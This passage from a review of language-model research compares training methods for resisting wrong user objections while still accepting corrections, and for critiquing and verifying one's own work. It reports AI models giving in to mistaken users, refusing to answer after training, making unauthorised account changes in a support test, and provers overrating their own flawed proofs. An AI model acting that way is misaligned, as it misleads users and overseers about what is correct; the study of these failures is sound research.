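| Llama 3.1 70B, resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −1.08 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.34 | +0.18 |

Resist-only training made the two smaller models more stubborn, raising the threshold by about 1 and slightly lowering discrimination. Balanced training raised discrimination by 0.6 to 0.9 in all three models, and they still accepted about as many corrections as before, or more.

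The resist-only result for the 70B model is harder to interpret, because the model kept fewer right answers after the training than before it. In some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions, which counts as a failure in both columns. On a test that only asked "Are you sure?" after each answer, the resist-only model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while the original model's fell by 33 points, from 73.1% to 40.1%. The small drop makes the resist-only model look excellent, but it had answered only 43.9% of the questions correctly before it was challenged. The balanced model started at 73.2% and ended at 73.4%.

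Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a balanced model decides when to switch answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative together predicted the decision with 96% accuracy. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had therefore learned to compare the plausibility of the two answers with little regard for tone, which is close to what Sperber and colleagues call vigilance toward content.

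This skill may not help a model that is rereading its own work, because it depends on having two answers to compare, and in these tests the other speaker supplied the second one. The gain in accepting corrections isn't transfer, since half of the training pairs rewarded accepting them.

### The same trade-off with newer models

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests the trade-off on four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. A model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one, and the researchers record how often it updates. In some trials, the user presents the note's contents as a personal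 belief.

Before training, three of the four models gave in on 50% to 74% of their right answers, and Qwen3 8B gave in on 17%. All four updated on 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when they received the note. They updated less often, on 40% to 56%, when the same content came as the user's own view.

Ma and colleagues then used preference training to teach each model to keep its right answers under pressure. The training made three of the models give in less often on all four question sets, but in 9 of those 12 cases the model also updated less on at least one version of the evidence. The clearest loss was in Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking set, where it gave in 33 points less often but also updated 54 points less often after reading the note. Qwen3, which rarely gave in before the training, gave in more often on all four sets afterward.

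The count of nine overstates how regular the trade-off is, because it includes some very small losses. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, for example, Llama 3.2 3B counts as having a trade-off because it updated 1.2 points less often in response to the user's version, even though it updated 5 points more often in response to the note. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 gave in 42 points less often and updated about 10 points more often, and its training included no positive examples of updating. Resistance training can evidently make a model more discerning, at least on some material, but it doesn't do so reliably.

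Two features of the test also limit what it shows. The notes always supported the right answer, so a model could get a perfect score by trusting every note and ignoring every bare claim, without checking either. Each model was also scored on the questions it got wrong after its own training, so the set of questions varied somewhat between comparisons.

Many training studies don't measure whether the model becomes harder to correct. Irpan and colleagues, for example, measured resistance to wrong suggestions and ordinary accuracy, and a model that had become impossible to correct would still do well on both.

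### Training on both kinds of objection

The obvious remedy is to train a model both to resist bad objections and to accept good evidence. When Ma and colleagues combined the two kinds of training data, most of the large losses disappeared. On the fact-checking set, Llama 3.1 gave in to bad objections 26 points less often than before training and updated on good evidence slightly more often. But the two abilities did not both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, three of which involved Qwen3.

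Reinforcement learning can base the reward on how a model's answer changes from its first attempt to its second. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a science question, gave it a critical, neutral or approving comment that did not reveal the answer, and let it answer again. They chose the tone at random, so the model couldn't learn that criticism always means it should change its answer. The rewards were as follows.

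| First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.1 |

These weights affect the model's threshold for switching answers as well as its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model has narrowed a question down to two answers, and its first has probability p of being right. Keeping it earns 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, and switching earns (1 − p) − p. Keeping is better when 1.6p > 1.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.41. A reward for the final answer alone would put the cutoff at 0.5. Xu and colleagues' weights therefore slightly favor keeping the first answer, and beyond that the model can earn more only by getting better at judging which answer is right.

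Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and from 45.4% to 55.6% in the 9-billion-parameter model. Training on the final answer alone brought little improvement from the first answer to the second, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning tended to increase both corrections and caving. Some of the accuracy gain may come from a separate model of the same size, which Xu and colleagues also trained to settle on the final answer.

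This training is much closer to practice in self-correction than to training against misleading users. The comments contain no facts, so a model that fixes its answer has to find the error itself. Its results are good evidence that resisting bad objections and correcting mistakes can improve together, but not that learning to resist objections makes a model better at correcting mistakes.

### How firmly a model holds its answers

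Even without special training against sycophancy, the ordinary stages that follow pretraining change how a model responds to disagreement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of open-weight models from pretraining to release. They separated how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. For a model whose own answer is â and a claim in favour of x,

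gap = log P(â) − log P(x)

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If the gap is 1 and a user's suggestion has a push of 2, the model switches. If training raises the gap to 5, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, even though its push is still 2.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the margin by which models favored their preferred answer about 2 to 20 times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When a source's claim appeared in the same prompt as the question, the post-trained models switched answers less often than their pretrained versions, mainly because they favored their initial answers more strongly. Both versions ranked sources in much the same order, with a professor above an unreliable stranger, and in several families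 the most persuasive sources influenced the post-trained models even more than the pretrained ones.

Greater firmness protects wrong answers just as well as right ones, so the lower switching rate is no sign of better judgement.

In conversation the models changed in the opposite direction. When a user replied to a right answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept the answer, while every released model abandoned it more often than its pretrained version did. This was true even for the answers the models held most firmly. When the user also named an alternative, the released models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came with the original question.

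*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how flawed human feedback could cause preference training to increase sycophancy. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Tülu 3 gave in to bare objections most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it give in less. OLMo 2 gave in more after every training stage.

So a model can be too firm and too compliant at once, as Gemma was in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

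### Do giving in and updating share a mechanism?

One possible reason for the trade-off is that a model uses the same machinery to defer to a user's mistake as to learn from a reliable source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that the machinery is at least partly shared. They compared existing models, added instructions, shifted internal activations and deleted weights, but did not retrain any model.

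In a comparison of existing models, after a model answered a question, a user or a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, endorsed a different answer. On half the questions, the model's answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Opus 5 is therefore far less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

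These percentages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they can't show which model is more discerning, but they do show that Opus 5 made little distinction between a user and a better source. Opus 5 might also simply have held its answers more firmly against every kind of claim. To rule out such differences between models, Shapira and colleagues changed one model at a time. They added instructions not to defer to the user and, in open-weight models, also shifted internal activations. Both methods reduced deference to trustworthy sources as well as to users, although the instructions mentioned only users. Across the frontier models, the reductions in deference to users and to trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87.

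The pruning experiment tests the shared mechanism more directly. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user, and estimated how much deleting each weight w would affect the response. If ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the response is less likely, then setting w to zero changes it by approximately

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means that deleting the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. They made the same estimate for ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. Then they set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, out of several billion in total, to zero. They did not use any examples of a model learning from a reliable source to choose which weights to delete.

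In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the rate of giving in from 57% to 38% on new questions with familiar wording, and from 85% to 49% when the user objected after the answer. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen similar weights had no effect. The next table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model toward the answer the claim named.

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After pruning | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After pruning |
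|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

Weights chosen only for their role in sycophancy also help a model learn from reliable sources. Pruning them is unlikely to have weakened this ability through general damage, since the pruned models did about as well as before on most standard tests and could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

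Pruning made Llama less discerning and Qwen slightly more so. In Llama, correct claims lost about half their influence and wrong claims lost 35% to 40%, so pruning weakened useful corrections more than bad advice. In Qwen, correct claims lost 25% to 30% and wrong claims lost 36% to 42%.

Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources also share only some of their weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used different examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours may well rely on enough separate weights for training to change one without the other, though pruning did not achieve this.

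Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They ranked the components of each model by how much they contributed to giving in and to updating. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same in both rankings. The average changes in internal activity that the two kinds of message caused also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

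The similarity in direction is weaker evidence than the pruning result. Both changes are measured against a conversation with no second message, so anything a model does whenever it receives a follow-up appears in both. Another reason for caution is that Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured a cosine of 0.785 between two similar directions but withdrew the result after finding values of 0.6 to 0.9 with shuffled labels.

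Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the two behaviours by removing the part their directions shared, then shifting the model's activations along what remained of each. The number of settings that improved updating without making the model give in more rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The largest gains were a few points, so separating the behaviours this way is possible but difficult.

### Giving the model room to reason

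Lee's experiments with reply length give the strongest reason to doubt that a model must become stubborn to resist users. Lee asked four small models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write freely up to a fixed number of tokens before giving a final letter. This challenge contains no information about the answer, so a model that corrects an error has to find the correction itself. The errors are also ones the models made naturally.

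The table compares short and long limits for the same model and questions. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. The d′ column is calculated from the two rates.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Cave rate | Correction rate | d′ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.22 | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.93 | +5.7 points |
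| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 0.35 | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 0.97 | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | 1.00 | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 1.79 | +3.9 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | 0.35 | +1.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | 0.43 | +2.2 points |

With more room, the Qwen models corrected far more of their errors, while their cave rates changed much less. Random switching can't explain this, because it would correct at most a third of the errors on four-option questions, and the Qwen models corrected more than that while keeping at least 86% of their right answers. OLMo 2 gained much less from the extra room.

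Lee expresses the effect on accuracy as a simple rule. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the cave rate and c the correction rate (here c is not the threshold). A challenge turns a share c of the wrong answers into right ones, which adds (1 − a)c to accuracy. It also turns a share k of the right answers into wrong ones, which subtracts ak. The overall change is therefore

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

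Setting Δ to zero and solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

a* = c / (c + k)

With long replies on MMLU, Qwen3 4B was right 66% of the time before being challenged (a = 0.66). When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (c = 0.432) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (k = 0.136). It gained 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 and lost 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, a net gain of 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy is 0.432 / 0.568 = 0.76. If these two rates stayed the same, challenging every answer would stop helping on questions where the model was already right more than 76% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo 2 was right 76.6% of the time, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

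For any model, a challenge helps only if c/k is greater than a/(1 − a), because the rule is arithmetic. A model that is right 66% of the time needs to correct its errors at about twice the rate at which it abandons correct answers, and one that is right 95% of the time needs to correct them at 19 times that rate. This is why the stubborn run in the invented example near the start raised accuracy on the easy set but lowered it on the hard set.

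Lee also tested whether correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones share a mechanism. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, using the model's internal states after the challenge but before it replied, then tested whether the probe could also predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe beat chance in all three models tested and improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone, but it added nothing with long replies. This suggests that a general tendency to change the answer drives both behaviours when a model must reply at once, and that reasoning separates them.

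The distinction may explain some of the conflict with the other studies. Shapira and colleagues' prompts asked only for the letter of an option, and Yao and colleagues measured the first token of the answer. Lee would expect caving and correcting to rise and fall together under these conditions. When Lee shifted the activations of Qwen3 4B and read its answer without any reasoning, both fell, caving from 6.1% to zero and corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

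Lee did not train any models against sycophancy, so resist-only training might still damage a model's ability to correct itself even when the model reasons at length. To settle this, researchers could train a model to resist wrong objections, then give it the same bare challenge with short and long replies. If the damage appeared only with short replies, developers could avoid much of it by letting the model think. Lee's models were also small and ran at reduced numerical precision, and every question was multiple-choice.

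### Instructions, evidence and actions

Giving a model room to reason doesn't always make it discerning. Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model had answered the same way four times, so its errors were consistent. The user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the correct answer if the model had been wrong. Most of the models were still poor at telling the two cases apart, even though their replies could run to 2,048 tokens.

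Only the two GPT-6 models did well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 and negative thresholds, so they yielded readily to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. The test can't show why the GPT-6 models did better, since OpenAI's models differ from the others in size, data and training.

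Naming a textbook as a source made five models more likely to yield to the user, even though they couldn't consult it. It also made four models worse at telling when the user was right. The comparison is imperfect because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. But recognising the real textbooks should have helped a model tell the two cases apart, which makes the decline more striking.

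Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to recheck their answer when a user objected, but to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to yield to both right and wrong users, and its discrimination did not improve. Ministral 3B hardly changed how often it yielded. The instruction did help Llama discriminate, which had been giving in to nearly everyone. When users claimed authority, Llama's cave rate fell from 97% to 11%, but its correction rate also fell from 99% to 38%. Training a model to do this might work better than prompting it, but the prompt, like resist-only training, mainly changed the models' threshold for yielding.

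Yielding on answers also did not predict how the models acted as agents. In a second test, each model worked as a customer-support agent that could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made an unauthorised change and made the change for at least 98% of verified users. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes, mostly for users who claimed authority, and Ministral 8B refused half of the verified users.

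The difference probably comes from the kind of evidence available. In the support task, the system reports whether the user is verified, so the model only has to apply a rule to a fact it can see. When a user disputes an answer to a science question, the model has to work out who is right. A model that applies such rules perfectly may therefore still be poor at judging objections, and finding its own errors is usually more like settling the science dispute than checking the account.

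A model can be good at a task without being good at judging advice about it, according to *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six frontier models on finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and selecting a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 gave the models advice that was either helpful or meant to mislead. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

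Success without advice was only weakly correlated with success under malicious advice (correlation 0.28, p = 0.25). The estimate uses 18 pairs of model and task, with only 4 to 10 problems per task, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. These results suggest that skill doesn't guarantee vigilance, but they are too imprecise to show that the two are unrelated.

The models had some ability to tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, every model's average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for malicious advice. The researchers then built software around the models that used these ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness and compare it with the model's unaided performance. With this software, the models regained roughly their unaided performance under malicious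 advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. This required no retraining, because the models could already judge the advice but had not acted on their judgement.

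## Does learning to criticise others' answers help a model find its own errors?

Learning to criticise others' answers only slightly helps a model find its own errors, unless the training also rewards it for judging its own work accurately. Critique training makes models better at judging other models' solutions, and often improves their own first answers too. But in the closest thing to a direct test, a model that had got much better at repairing wrong solutions barely improved when it reviewed its own.

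This result is disappointing because critique training had a better chance of transferring than training against injected instructions or misleading users. Those methods mostly teach a model what to disregard, whereas critique training requires it to examine the content and find the step that went wrong. That skill should apply to any text, including the model's own.

### Three outcomes that look alike

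Critique training can make a model better at critiquing work by people or other models, giving good first answers, or detecting its own errors. Only the last is self-skepticism, but researchers sometimes describe the other two in terms that suggest it.

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained critics to choose the better of two replies in which a model calls a tool, and reported that the critics' feedback improved "self-correction". In that test, one model made the tool call, a separate critic reviewed it, and the first model revised it, so the first model never had to find its own errors. The trained critic raised accuracy by 11.4 points compared with no critic, but an untrained critic raised it by 9.4 points.

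Better first answers are also misleading because a model that has improved at mathematics can repair an old mistake by solving the problem again, without noticing what was wrong with its first attempt. It may also answer well but revise badly. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on first answers poorly predicted what happened after a critical comment, because useful corrections and harmful changes could cancel out.

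Critique training began as a way to help people check models' work when they would find it hard to assess alone. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace it to Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2022 fine-tuned models to write critiques in ordinary language, judge whether an answer was right, and correct it. In 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the same idea to code review. To train it, people inserted bugs into programs for it to find and gave feedback on its critiques.

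### Learning to criticise instead of imitate

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used supervised fine-tuning in an unusual way. Instead of learning to reproduce good answers, the model read a question together with someone's answer, which was often wrong, and learned to reproduce a critique of it. Training maximises

log P(critique | question, answer)

The questions and answers came from educational websites and were mostly about mathematics. GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct. When the researchers read 50 of the critiques, they found inaccuracies in roughly a fifth.

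At test time the trained models simply answered questions, with no critique. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Best imitation training | Critique training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The middle column shows the best result from three versions of training in which the model imitated the original answers, answers GPT-4o had approved, or answers GPT-4o had written. The last version also learned from GPT-4o, so the gain can't come merely from access to a stronger model. It doesn't come from critiques being longer than answers either, since Qwen2.5-Math still scored 55.2% when trained on shorter critiques.

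Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced 20% of Qwen3 4B's programming exercises with the task of judging whether another model's program was correct. The model then solved 59.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 2.4 points more than after training on exercises alone. The researchers also used this test to choose which version of the model to keep, so the score may be slightly too high. Training on judgement alone made the model worse at producing complete answers.

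The results above all concern first answers, but Wang and colleagues also had their trained Qwen2.5-Math criticise its own solutions. In one version, it solved, criticised and corrected within a single reply. In the other, it criticised its solution in a separate step and started again if it found a fault, up to eight times.

Neither version of self-critique helped. With the same small amount of randomness in its choice of words, the model scored 78.8% on the MATH benchmark when it answered directly, 77.2% when it included a critique in the same reply, and 77.9% when the critique was separate. Across two benchmarks and three levels of randomness, self-critique did worse than direct answering in 10 of 12 comparisons, though never by more than 2.5 points.

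The model missed some real errors and rejected some right answers. One question asked how many pairings of a bowl with a glass are possible, given four bowls and four glasses in the same four colours. In one attempt the model answered 1, wrongly assuming that the colours must match, and then approved this answer in its critique. In another it correctly answered 16, but in its critique it agreed that 4 × 4 = 16 and then marked the solution incorrect.

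The model had learned to write critiques and its answers had improved, but it gained nothing from criticising itself. Wang and colleagues give no self-critique figures for the model before training, though, so the training may still have reduced a large loss from self-critique to a small one.

They also trained a second version of Qwen2.5-Math on critiques of its own solutions. Its first answers were nearly as good as those of the version trained on critiques of other sources' solutions (55.1% against 57.1%). The two versions differ mainly in whose errors they were trained on, so comparing how well each criticised its own answers would have been a much better test of transfer. It would have shown whether practice on one's own errors matters, but they reported self-critique results only for the version trained on others' solutions.

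### Own and others' solutions under one rule

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's critiques of its own answers and of others' answers by the same rule. It counts a critique as successful if the correction that follows reaches the right answer. Some earlier benchmarks judged a critique only by whether its verdict on the solution was right. When people read critiques from one of these benchmarks, they judged 26% of them to be low quality even though the verdict was correct.

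In self-critique, a model answers a question, then reviews and corrects its own solution. In cross-critique, it reviews a prepared solution to the same question, and half of these are right. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | First answer | After self-critique | After cross-critique (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
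| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

The five ordinary models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points when they reviewed their own solutions and gained between 5.1 and 11.0 when they reviewed prepared ones. These changes aren't directly comparable, because a model that starts with 64% of its answers right has fewer errors to fix and more right answers it could make wrong.

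The gains on prepared solutions may also not come from skill at criticism. Four of the five ordinary models were less accurate after cross-critique than when they answered the questions themselves. Llama, for example, was right 56.0% of the time alone and 55.8% after reviewing someone else's solution. It could have done as well by ignoring that solution and solving the problem itself. Tang and colleagues designed their prompt and a later check to discourage this, but a critic may still rely on re-solving the problem as it reads. Re-solving fixes many of other models' errors but few of the critic's own, because a second attempt will often fail in the same way.

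Most of the losses from self-critique came from two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. On the other six sets, self-critique made little difference to the ordinary models, whose average changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2.

The only reasoning model, o1-mini, was also the only model to improve through self-critique, by an average of 3.3 points. But its first answers were unusually poor on two sets, scoring 68.1% on school science questions, where Llama got 88.6%, and 20.1% on college mathematics, where every other model got at least 40%. Perhaps the scoring program failed to recognise some of its answers because of their format. After self-critique, its scores on those two sets rose by 19.4 and 24.0 points, while its scores on the other six fell by an average of 2.9 points. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models criticise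 themselves well, although o1-mini was clearly the best at reviewing prepared solutions.

### A critic trained on other models' mistakes

Tang and colleagues' method, SCRIT, trains a model on critiques it wrote itself. The model they used, Qwen2.5 72B, tended to approve wrong solutions when it reviewed them without help, so they showed it a correct solution to the same problem while it wrote the training critiques.

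The model first analysed the correct solution to identify the main ideas and likely pitfalls. It then checked the other solution step by step, stopped at the first error, gave a verdict and corrected the solution from that point. Next it reviewed its correction, and the researchers kept the critique only if this review found no errors. About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed. The researchers trained the model on 170,000 of these, split evenly between critiques of correct and incorrect solutions, to produce the critique without seeing the correct solution.

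The training solutions all came from seven other models, but the tests included solutions by Qwen2.5 72B itself. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether training on others' errors helps a model handle its own. The table shows how often the corrections were right on questions from RealCritic.

| Solutions under review | Qwen2.5 72B, before | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
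| Prepared, all wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Prepared, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

The gain shrinks from 10.3 points on wrong solutions to 1.2 on the model's own, partly because most of the model's own solutions were already right. In *RealCritic*, the same model's first answers were wrong about 36% of the time. If training had helped with those errors as much as with the prepared ones, and had not made any right answers wrong, the gain should have been about 0.36 × 10.3 = 3.7 points. The same calculation predicts 5.2 points for the set that was half wrong, where the actual gain was 4.4. The skill therefore transferred well to a new mixture of prepared solutions, but the model achieved only about a third of the expected gain on its own solutions.

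Even that third depends on one set of questions, MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points. The average gain over the other seven sets was 0.2 points. If the model's first answers were about as accurate here as in *RealCritic* (64.0%), self-critique still made them slightly less accurate after training. In that case, training reduced the harm done by self-critique but didn't make it useful.

The contrast may be sharper than the table shows, because the prepared errors probably include some of Qwen's own. Qwen2.5 72B was one of the models that supplied RealCritic's prepared solutions, and when several models got a question wrong, the benchmark used the strongest model's solution. However, the model's "own" solutions came from the version before training, so nobody tested the trained critic on answers it had just written.

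A different critic could probably have fixed some of the remaining errors. After training, Qwen trailed o1-mini by 1.6 points on the wrong prepared solutions but by 2.9 points on Qwen's own solutions, even though those had fewer errors to fix. Qwen's own errors were harder for it than for o1-mini, which could be due to leniency or to gaps in Qwen's knowledge.

### Mistakes that the critic shares

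*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Six models that can read images answered questions about medical scans, and each model then judged wrong answers from all six. It did this in a new conversation, without being told who had written the answer.

All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how plausible each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

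Role can't explain this, because the answers didn't appear in the model's own turn. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same error, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. They seem to have misread the scan the same way each time. Familiar wording may also have contributed, and the models were small, but the result shows how a critic can be good at judging others' answers and poor at judging its own without any bias toward its own work.

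More practice on others' errors would probably not remove this limit, because a model's own errors are concentrated where it lacks knowledge. Jin and colleagues had some success with a procedure that brought in new evidence. The model identified one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

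### Rewarding a prover for honesty

Developers can also reward accurate self-assessment directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step, so checking the final answer is not enough.

They first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs by a related DeepSeek model as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is based on

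R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then used the verifier's scores to train a prover, the model that writes the proofs. The prover could improve a proof when given the faults the verifier had found. But when they prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

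The prover's overconfidence is especially relevant to transfer because the training procedure starts each prover as a copy of the verifier. If the overconfident prover started this way, it had already learned to find faults in proofs, and either did not apply that skill to its own or lost it while learning to write proofs. But Shao and colleagues do not say which version of the prover they observed, so it may not have been trained as a verifier.

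Their remedy was to make the prover's self-assessment part of its reward:

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the closeness of the prover's score for its own proof to the verifier's score, multiplied by a rating of the prover's written analysis. The prover gets no reward unless it follows the required format. The table shows the total reward when the written analysis gets full marks.

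| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover claims 0 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

If a proof has failed, the prover receives a reward of 0.24 for saying so and nothing for calling the proof perfect. A perfect proof receives at least 0.76, so writing a bad proof and reporting it accurately is worse than writing a good one. The best strategy is to find and fix the errors before finishing.

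The reward penalises false claims of success and false claims of failure equally. Suppose the prover believes its proof has probability p of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. If its written analysis would be rated equally well either way, claiming a score of 1 adds 0.24p to its expected reward and claiming 0 adds 0.24(1 − p), so the prover should claim success whenever p is above one half. A developer who wanted a more cautious prover would need to penalise false claims of success more heavily.

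After this training, the prover could tell its better proofs from its worse ones. It made 32 separate attempts at each of a set of difficult competition problems and scored them itself. The attempts it scored highest were significantly better than the average attempt. Its proofs also improved as it revised them up to seven times. When it failed to solve a problem, it could typically identify the real faults in its proof.

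The main weakness of this evidence is that Shao and colleagues report no prover trained the same way but without the reward for self-assessment. The improvement followed the change in reward, but they also kept improving the verifier and the prover over several rounds. The verifier that had trained the prover also graded the 32 attempts. However, mathematicians confirmed the best results, including complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

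### From one's own errors to others'

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that does have a proper comparison, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one version for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

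Training the models to solve problems did not make them better at judging their own solutions, but the models trained to judge also became better at solving problems. Their average accuracy at solving was within 1.5 points of that of the models trained to solve problems. Their ability to judge also carried over to solutions from a different model, as the next table shows.

| Accuracy in judging another model's solutions | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own |
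|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Skill at judging one's own work therefore carried over to judging others' work, at least in the two smaller models, while SCRIT showed little transfer in the opposite direction. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the asymmetry is only suggestive. One possible reason is that a model can often judge someone else's solution by comparing it with the answer it would have given. That comparison works badly on its own solutions, so training on those may force it to learn another way of checking that works on anyone's.

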